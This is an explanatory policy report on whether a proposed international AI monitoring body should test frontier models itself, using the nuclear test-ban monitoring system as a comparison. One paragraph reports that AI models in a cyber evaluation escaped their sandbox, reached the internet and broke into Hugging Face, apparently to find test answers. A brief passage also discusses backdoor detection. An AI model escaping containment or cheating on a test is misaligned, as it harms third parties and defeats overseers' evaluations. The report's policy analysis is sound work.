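# Should an international AI monitoring body test AI models itself?

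## What would an international AI monitoring body do, and what is a model evaluation?

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is a short political statement that 22 leaders issued on 21 September 2026, alongside the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the statement. In its most ambitious line, the leaders ask states to explore creating an international institution for such models. By early December 2026 no such institution existed, and its supporters had not specified most of its powers. One open question is whether its own staff should test AI models, or whether it should only gather and pass on information produced by others.

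The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains requests to three groups. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and look into an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, agreed in advance, at which action or consultation is due.

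The leaders did not say who the qualified evaluators are. They could be private firms, national institutes or the new institution's staff. "Enable verification" is equally vague, since the institution could do this by running tests itself or by publishing a common test protocol and leaving the testing to others. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the statement is not binding, names no thresholds and creates no global testing regime. According to *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026), Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally like a UN institution modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. He left the form open to avoid losing governments that are wary of the UN. Støre also made the IAEA comparison, as *Norway, Finland propose international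 body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reported. The comparison does not settle whether the new institution would test models itself, because IAEA staff both collect states' declarations and take their own measurements.

The 22 signatures represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, were absent at the launch, as were Britain and France. The British prime minister preferred to work on safety standards through the G20 during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

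France did not sign the September statement at its launch. On 9 November it hosted and signed a separate, similarly named text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of that one too. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories cite the September statement as groundwork and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, but found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

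UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September statement the day it was launched and urged member states to explore the institution it describes, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. He also welcomed a brief on the loss of human control over AI from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 40-member panel is the closest thing the UN has to a monitoring body, though the resemblance is slight. Its task is to write an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

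### Monitoring data and model evaluations

Monitoring data is information about AI development that somebody gathers without testing a model. Computing use is a good example. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a government reports a training run on its territory which used 100,000 AI chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run kept the chips busy at 40 per cent of that rate. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

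100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A monitoring body could compare that figure with the site's electricity use and with chip sales, and ask questions if they don't match. It would then know roughly how large the training run was, but not what the resulting model can do.

Monitoring data also includes chip counts, power use, incident reports and developers' own test results. A body that receives a company's test results is gathering data rather than testing models, because the company ran the tests.

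A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a typical cyber evaluation, testers place the model in a closed-off computer environment, give it software with a security weakness, and count how often it produces a working attack. OpenAI ran a similar evaluation in July 2026, partly on an unreleased model with reduced refusals. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently because they expected to find the answers there. The Decoder gives OpenAI's account in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's later disclosure of the break-in gave everyone else monitoring data, which is a different kind of information from evaluation results.

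An evaluation produces a finding, a statement of fact such as "the model completed this task in 3 of 10 attempts". At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. More attempts narrow the range, but a different prompt, better tools or more time for the model can shift it entirely.

### Access to the model

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. At the lowest level, which researchers call black-box access, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer would.

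A tester may also get a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If a model with these protections refuses to write an attack, the tester learns that the safeguards worked but little about whether the model could have written it. That capability matters if somebody later bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. Even with the safeguards removed, the tester may only be able to query the model, without access to its internal workings.

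*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several grades of deeper access, which let an evaluator examine a model's internals. With grey-box access, the evaluator sees some of the internals, such as the activity of the model's artificial neurons or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With full white-box access, the evaluator sees everything, including the parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. The paper also describes an intermediate grade, de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot take a copy.

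Deeper grades of access allow tests that queries alone do not. An evaluator who can measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes can look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. An evaluator limited to queries would have to find the phrase by chance. Tlaie and Farrell compare purely black-box testing to biology without a microscope.

When Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025, outside assessments were mostly black-box. Giving outsiders deeper access is difficult in large part because it gives thieves, including hostile states, another way to steal the model or tamper with it. Tlaie and Farrell regarded tests on the developer's own premises as the best format, but not yet feasible. They also doubted that an international regulator was realistic in the near term, and proposed that national authorities accredit outside evaluators in the meantime.

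Developers run many evaluations themselves. OpenAI, for example, rates its models against "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity levels that it defined. Independent organisations also run evaluations, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments have begun to share what they learn. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries committed to explore sharing testing practice between AISI and its counterpart AI Norway, though the statement creates no legal obligations.

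### Four steps of verification

Testing is only one way of doing one part of verification. A verification system has to collect information, analyse it, judge whether someone has broken a rule, and respond. These steps are easy to confuse, so an example may help. A treaty might forbid developers to release any model that completes a certain cyberattack in more than half of its attempts.

Collecting means getting the evidence, either by asking the developer for its results or by running the test. If the model succeeds 3 times in 10, analysing means working out what that result shows: whether the testers set the task up properly, whether the model had its safeguards on, and whether ten attempts are enough. Ten are too few here, because the range given above extends past one half. Judging means deciding whether the developer, or the state responsible for it, has complied with the treaty. This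 compliance judgement requires more than the finding, because somebody must also decide what the rule means, how much doubt to tolerate and whether any excuse counts. Responding means acting on that judgement, with anything from a quiet consultation to sanctions.

Different people can take different steps. The organisation that watches for nuclear test explosions, for instance, collects and analyses data but leaves the judging to states. At the other extreme, one government can act on its own judgement. In June 2026 a US government directive, prompted by concern about a reported way around safeguards, required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. The episode raised questions about what the evidence was and how anyone could review it, according to Biometric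 Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

A model can cross a capability threshold without anybody having broken a rule; the crossing may only oblige states to meet. If states define the threshold as a test score, saying that a model has crossed it is close to a finding. If they define it loosely, such as "could give serious help to an attacker", somebody has to judge whether the model has crossed it before the meeting can begin. The signatories of the September statement want states to meet when a threshold is crossed, but they have not said who would declare that this has happened.

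### A ladder of powers

It helps to set out the powers a monitoring body might have in rough order of how much they ask of states:

1. Distributing data. The body collects monitoring data and sends it on to its members.
2. Screening data. Its staff check the data for gaps and contradictions, such as electricity use that does not fit the declared number of chips, and flag what looks wrong.
3. Reviewing others' tests. Staff examine the methods and records of evaluations that developers or national institutes ran, and comment on their quality.
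4. Testing by consent. Staff run their own evaluations on a model after its developer and the host state, the state in whose jurisdiction the developer works, have agreed.
5. Compelling access. The body can test a model even when the developer or the host state would rather refuse, because a treaty or a law obliges them to admit it.
6. Declaring a breach. The body announces that a state or a developer has broken a rule.

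"Evaluation authority" means the right to test models with the body's own staff and methods, so it covers only two items on the list: testing by consent and compelling access. A data-only body distributes and screens data, and could also review other people's tests as long as it runs none itself and draws no conclusion about compliance.

Authority to declare a breach is separate from authority to test models. The ladder is a little misleading here, because a body could declare a breach without testing anything. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, for example, chip and power records alone could be enough to establish a breach. Conversely, a body could have the right to test every frontier model in the world and still be limited to reporting findings, such as "3 of 10", and leaving its members to argue about what follows. Whether states would treat such a body as a judge anyway is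 disputed.

Current proposals divide these powers differently. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards five days after the September statement. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update notes that a convention would not settle whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another, or whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. If countries did recognise each other's evaluations, a body that only reviews tests might have plenty of them to review.

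### Early warning and deterrence

How far up the ladder the body needs to go depends on its purpose, and there are two candidates. Early warning means learning of a dangerous capability or event soon enough to act on it. Deterrence means discouraging violations by making it likely enough that violators will be caught and face serious consequences.

Early warning and deterrence may require different powers. Early warning depends heavily on speed and candour, and even a tentative signal can be useful. Consent could be enough for it, because a developer worried about its own model may gladly let testers in. Deterrence has to work on developers or states that would prefer to hide something, and they can refuse consent. It also requires a response that violators fear, which testing alone cannot provide. But a body known for punishing people may hear less from those who could have warned it.

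People who want the body to test models argue that if it only collected data, it would warn too late and deter no one. Chip counts measure the size of a development effort, not the abilities of the resulting models, and incident reports arrive after the incident. Developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests, which Tlaie and Farrell give as a reason for outside evaluation. Supporters of testing also argue that a state has little reason to fear being caught if it expects nobody to examine its models. The UN's scientific panel has warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the Security Council on 23 September for evaluation and verification systems that keep pace with AI development, so that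 states can see what frontier models are capable of and check one another's commitments.

People who would limit the body to sharing data argue that testing models will make it a judge, whatever its charter says, and that states will dispute its findings or never let it in. Somebody has to choose the tasks, the prompts and the level of access, and a government that dislikes the result can attack each choice. The United States already resists much weaker arrangements. It voted against the scientific panel, which runs no tests, and its delegate said that it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly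 to the Security Council* (2026). Other governments have objected too. In November a UN committee split 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, over a draft on the UN's role in convening talks about non-military AI, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists the European Union among the objectors. Supporters of a data-only body argue that it has a better chance of getting the countries with the frontier developers to join because it asks less of them.

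## How does a body that only shares data work in the nuclear test ban?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is the closest existing model for a body that only shares data. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. It sends the recordings and its own analysis to member governments, which decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, so the CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission, but it has more than two decades of sensor data.

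### From a tremor to a government's conclusion

A 2020 tremor in western China is a useful example of how the CTBTO handles an ordinary event. The tremor, of about magnitude 4, shook part of Xinjiang at 10:38 universal time on 22 June. In 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in the same region 80 minutes before the tremor. The tremor was probably unrelated to the alleged test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, places it about 200 kilometres from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and describes a connection as unlikely.

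The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 are seismic and record vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound waves in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 collect air samples and measure their radioactivity. The stations send their data to Vienna with a digital signature that would reveal tampering.

Seismic stations record noise constantly, so software has to pick out the signals. It compares the average strength of the vibrations over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold. Waves from a single source reach nearby stations before distant ones. Computers at the International Data Centre, the CTBTO's analysis department, use these delays to work out which signals came from the same event, and where and when it happened. Kitov reports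 in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) that the data centre matched 19 recordings of the P wave, the fastest kind of seismic wave, for the Xinjiang tremor.

The data centre sends out a first automatic list of events after one hour and fuller lists after four and six hours, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. On that timetable, governments would have seen the Xinjiang tremor at about 11:40 at the earliest. Human analysts then correct the automatic results and look for events that the software missed. They are due to publish a bulletin within two days, and about 40 per cent of the events in it do not come from the last automatic list. The bulletin gives the tremor a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero, whereas the US Geological Survey recorded what appears to be the same tremor at magnitude 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometres. The difference in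 depth matters because nobody could bury a bomb 10 kilometres down.

The data centre also produces a screened version of the bulletin, which leaves out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. It sets the criteria cautiously, so the screening is very unlikely to remove a nuclear explosion but leaves in many harmless events. Coxhead and Jepsen wrote in *Putting the CTBT into practice* (2009) that the system reported about 100 events a day that might need a closer look. They considered the main difficulty in daily work to be recognising a suspicious event among the natural ones.

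Seismic waves can suggest that something exploded, but they cannot reliably show that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles and gases can show this, but wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station, and sampling and processing take at least two more days. An air sample also does not show where the material came from, so analysts use weather data to trace its possible paths backwards.

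Member states can get all of this, including the raw recordings. Many have a national data centre, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. Some centres only read the CTBTO's bulletins. Others reprocess the raw data with their own methods and add satellite images or recordings from national sensors. The centres advise their governments, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

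### Why the data centre gives no verdict

Under Part I, paragraph 18 of the treaty's Protocol, states receive the data centre's products free of charge, and the products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". States remain responsible for those judgements.

The rule is stricter than it may look because it refers to the nature of an event rather than to compliance. Many treaties leave a gap between a finding and a compliance judgement, but this one leaves almost none because it allows no nuclear explosions of any size. Anyone who declares that a tremor under a state's territory was a nuclear explosion has come very close to accusing that state of a breach. If negotiators wanted to keep the power to accuse, they had to stop the data centre from judging whether an event was a nuclear explosion. It can report where and when an event happened, how large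 it was and which features it had.

Negotiators also disagreed about inspection requests based on a state's own intelligence. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that some wanted to bar these requests and others wanted to treat them differently. The final treaty allows national evidence. Equal access to shared data gives governments without spy satellites some protection against having to rely on a great power's word.

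The arrangement leaves a lot of technical work to states. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates assess compliance themselves and report to their members, whereas each member of the test ban has to interpret the evidence itself or find somebody it trusts to do so. The CTBTO gives states training and a software package called "NDC in a box" to help them build national data centres.

### Consultation and inspection

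The treaty provides for cases where data is not enough. Once it is in force, a state that suspects another of breaking it will be able to ask that state for an explanation, and the suspected state will have 48 hours to reply. The suspicious state can also ask the CTBTO's director-general for any relevant information the organisation holds. Or it can go to the Executive Council of 51 member states, which must obtain an answer and pass it on within 96 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can ask for more, and then for a special meeting of the council.

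Any member state will also be able to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 council members must approve. The CTBTO can then send up to 40 inspectors to an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, for as long as 130 days. They would begin by looking for cracks in the ground and for equipment, measuring radiation, taking gas samples and placing seismometers to catch aftershocks from a collapsing cavity. Later they could search underground with radar and magnetic measurements, and drill for radioactive samples. Coxhead and Jepsen warn that the geophysical methods are badly suited to searching wide areas. The inspectors therefore need a good idea of where to look.

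After an inspection, the inspectors would report their findings to all member states, and the Executive Council would consider whether the treaty had been broken. The full treaty therefore goes well beyond data sharing, because it gives an international team the right to collect its own evidence on a state's territory, but it leaves the judgement to states rather than to the CTBTO.

The 30-vote requirement could block an inspection that a powerful state opposed. Coxhead and Jepsen acknowledge this and note that states have made little use of comparable inspection rights in other treaties. They think the test ban could do better, because the sensors would usually have shown that something happened before anyone asked for an inspection. Council members would then be arguing about what it was and would find it harder to dismiss the request as a pretext.

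None of these mechanisms is available yet, so for now the CTBTO has to work with data alone. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the US advocacy group's director said that progress towards the missing ratifications had "ground to a halt" by September 2026. The CTBTO rehearsed inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014, and it scheduled another exercise in Namibia for 2026.

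### Detection record

By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 planned laboratories, or 91 per cent of all facilities, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These included all 11 ocean stations but only 54 of the 60 that monitor low-pitched sound in the air.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* reports that member states received the location, time, magnitude and depth within two hours. Detecting radioactive gas proved especially valuable for the first test, which was small. This is a strong technical record, but the case was politically easy. North Korea announced its tests and wanted other countries to know about them, so nobody had to prove that a government was lying.

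Smaller explosions are harder to detect. The CTBTO says it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. But a state could not safely cheat by testing just below that level, because the network often picks up weaker signals too. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state wanting to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network would have to stay below 100 tons. This figure is lower because it is based on a violator's risk of being detected, whereas the CTBTO's is the size it can reliably identify.

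### The June 2020 allegation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the waves that reach the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was looking for a pretext to resume its own tests.

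The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, responded the same day. In a statement from the CTBTO (2026), he said the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that. A casual reader could take this as clearing China. CSIS cited the statement to support its conclusion that the databases it had searched contained no seismic event at the test site that day.

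Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said that it fitted neither an earthquake nor mining. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the United States was partly relying on data that every member state could obtain.

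Floyd then said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the system can identify a nuclear test, so the recordings alone were not enough to establish their cause with any confidence. The CTBTO could therefore neither support the accusation nor rule it out. Floyd added that the treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions and disputed claims, but states can use them only after it enters into force.

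Other experts did not settle the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a weak signal from the Lop Nur region in its own analysis. The wave pattern could fit an explosion, but earthquakes can look similar, particularly when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's satellite images were also inconclusive.

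*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign policy institute SWP, makes the strongest case that a nuclear test took place. The US State Department puts the yield at 10 tons if the device was in direct contact with the rock. Setting off a device in a cavity, known as decoupling, can weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, so a decoupled device would have had a yield of 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that this is too large for the experiments the treaty permits and that the second event was the cavity collapsing, but it concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

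Neither argument is very strong. The estimate of 200 to 400 tons holds only if there was an explosion in a cavity, which is what the argument is meant to establish. Without that assumption the yield is about 10 tons, which conventional explosives could easily produce. A cavity collapses where the device went off, but Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. That counts against SWP's explanation unless the locations are badly wrong, which is possible with signals this weak. NORSAR also warned that it could not pin down the location.

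Kitov tried a more sensitive method on the CTBTO's recordings. He used 76 known events from the region as templates and searched three days of data for similar waveforms. The CTBTO's bulletin contained one event in the area for 22 June, and the search produced 12. Of the 30 events it found over the three days, 20 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and most lay in areas with known activity, which suggested mining and other industry. The search was automatic, so its results still needed an analyst's review, and Kitov did not identify any of the events as a nuclear test. But the exercise shows an advantage of sharing raw data, since an outside researcher could look six years later for events that the official bulletin had missed.

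An inspection soon after the event might have found radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity. Because there was no inspection and time has passed, the dispute is hard to resolve objectively, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs, or PISM (2026). Some governments have proposed voluntary substitutes for inspections. The Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the US test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency suggested that the United States, China and Russia bring radiation detectors to one another's permitted experiments.

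### Acceptable uncertainty

Governments were arguing about how much doubt to tolerate before the CTBTO existed. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections on each other's territory, which offered reassurance but also opportunities for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, each number reflected a government's political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

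An example with invented numbers shows why scientists could not have settled the choice between three and seven inspections. Suppose that 20 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have a 15 per cent chance of picking the test with three inspections and a 35 per cent chance with seven. A seismologist can calculate those odds and perhaps improve them by ruling out some tremors. But governments have to decide whether a 15 per cent risk of being caught is enough to deter the other side, and whether 35 per cent is worth letting in more foreign inspectors.

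Later in 1963, the negotiators signed a partial test ban treaty. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

The same kind of judgement applies to the CTBTO's threshold of 500 tonnes. Drawing on a 2012 report by the US National Academies, Liang writes that a state could use undetected tests below 100 tons to check a weapon's safety and develop some simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton to work on better designs. Governments may disagree about whether those gains are tolerable, given what the treaty prevents. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because its verifiability was limited.

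Better instruments can reduce the uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). But some uncertainty will remain, and a government that wants to reject the treaty can always cite it as a reason.

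### When data alone is enough

The CTBTO can achieve a lot without inspections because a nuclear explosion of any substantial size produces a physical signal that crosses borders, and a state cannot easily hide it from its neighbours. A new capability in an AI model produces no such signal. Host governments can interfere with monitoring stations on their own soil, but stations in other countries can still pick up the signal. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that in 2020 the US State Department complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The recording at the centre of the dispute came from Kazakhstan.

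Monitoring is also easier because the treaty bans one distinct act, an explosion at a particular place and moment. Analysts do not have to work out whether a state has exceeded a quota or misused a permitted facility. This advantage shrinks at very low yields. The nuclear powers understand the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, while experiments that stop short of one are legal. From hundreds of kilometres away, monitors may be unable to distinguish a tiny banned test from a permitted experiment, or to detect either.

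Finally, enough states and independent institutes can analyse the recordings to check one another's claims. When the United States said the 2020 signal was an explosion, Norwegian seismologists could examine the evidence and say it did not settle the question. A government without such expertise can read the CTBTO's bulletins, but in a disputed case the CTBTO will not tell it what the event was. The government then has to choose whose interpretation to trust. The countries with the best additional evidence may be parties to the dispute and may keep that evidence secret.

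## What could an AI body learn from data alone, and what would it miss?

Unlike a nuclear test, AI development produces little evidence that other countries can record from a distance. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a large data centre, but most of what a monitoring body would want to know is in records that developers, cloud companies and governments control.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks, checking that what developers declare about their large projects is true and checking that there are no undeclared large projects. Data can help with both tasks.

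### Chip inventories

An inventory records how many AI chips a country or company has and where they are. The number of chips puts an upper limit on how much training that country or company can do. A monitoring body can have this information before a training run starts, because the developer has to install the chips first. However, an inventory does not show what the chips are being used for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check an inventory of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. This needs no new technology and could start immediately if states let the inspectors in. The chips' locations could also be checked remotely. Servers around the world would send each chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal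 travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. However, each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread a single training run over several sites. But tracking chips depends on an accurate initial count and on stopping smugglers.

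A data-only body would depend on chip makers for sales records, on chip owners for inventories, and on the host state for permission to inspect, which the state may well refuse. War on the Rocks points out that monitoring chips and their use could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. A data-only body asks less of states than one that tests models, but it still needs information that governments like to keep secret.

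### Computing and power use

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable today. They could show a large training run while it is under way. However, each company sees only its own customers, and a developer that uses its own data centres doesn't appear in any cloud company's billing records.

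Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on operators who try to disguise their work. Even if operators disguise nothing, the software could flag many harmless jobs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20 runs, along with 49 harmless jobs. Staff would need the right to ask questions about all 68.

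Electricity use is a cruder measure. Operators and utilities already meter it. A big training run draws a lot of power for a long time, but so does a climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a state trying to hide a run.

A meter on the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. On that estimate, a programme that started now would be of little use before about 2032.

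### Declarations of training runs

In a declaration, a developer reports that it is training a model, where, and with how much computing. A treaty could require declarations before training starts. Existing laws use computing thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶. Ansari notes that, in practice, regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves.

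One way to check the figures is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms the entries and calculates how much chip time is unaccounted for. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips that ran for 90 days had 9 million chip-days available, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the verifier can account for 7.5 million chip-days, the remaining 1.5 million would allow about 5 × 10²⁵ operations at the same efficiency. The verifier can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations at that site, but not one of 10²⁵.

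Confirming the entries is the hard part. A verifier could repeat some of the declared work on other computers and check whether the results match, but both sides would have to trust those computers not to leak the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also consider devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use independently. They expect that a determined state could get around such equipment until researchers substantially improve it.

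### The gap between computing and capability

Even if all of these checks worked and the body knew how much computing went into every large model, it could still be badly wrong about what the models can do. This is the main argument that data alone is too weak.

Part of the problem is that algorithms improve, so developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. Suppose that a model needs 10²⁶ operations today to acquire some dangerous ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a developer will need only a ninth as much in two years:

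10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 each year, the amount falls to

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

With the chips from the earlier example, a 90-day run takes about 32,000 chips today. In two years it would take about 3,600 at the slower rate and 900 at the faster one. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss a run on 900 chips altogether. The operations needed for the capability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. Nobody knows the true rate precisely, which makes it hard to set a threshold that will still be useful in a few years.

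Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more projects, most of them harmless. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so even a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and some researchers want to raise the EU's to 10²⁶.

Training after the main run makes computing an even less reliable guide to a model's ability. Developers refine a model by, for example, rewarding good answers to problems, which can add a lot of ability with comparatively little computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI released earlier the same year. A body that ranked the two by training compute would probably have placed the weaker model higher.

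Better accounting rules would help somewhat. New York's RAISE Act counts the developer's later training towards its threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But somebody else may do the later training, or a developer may stay below the threshold by using distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers.

Computing data is still somewhat useful as a warning. Efficiency gains mean that an existing capability can be reproduced with less computing, but the first model to reach a new capability will often come from a developer with a great deal of computing. The body can therefore use records of large runs to decide where to look first, though they are much less useful for finding out who has caught up two years later.

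### Developers' own test results

Developers' test results are the only routine data that bears directly on capability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of a new model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results before they deploy it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that they must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

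The reports on internal use matter because developers can have a model for months before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. In a case like that, a public report at release would come half a year late, and a quarterly summary could come three months late.

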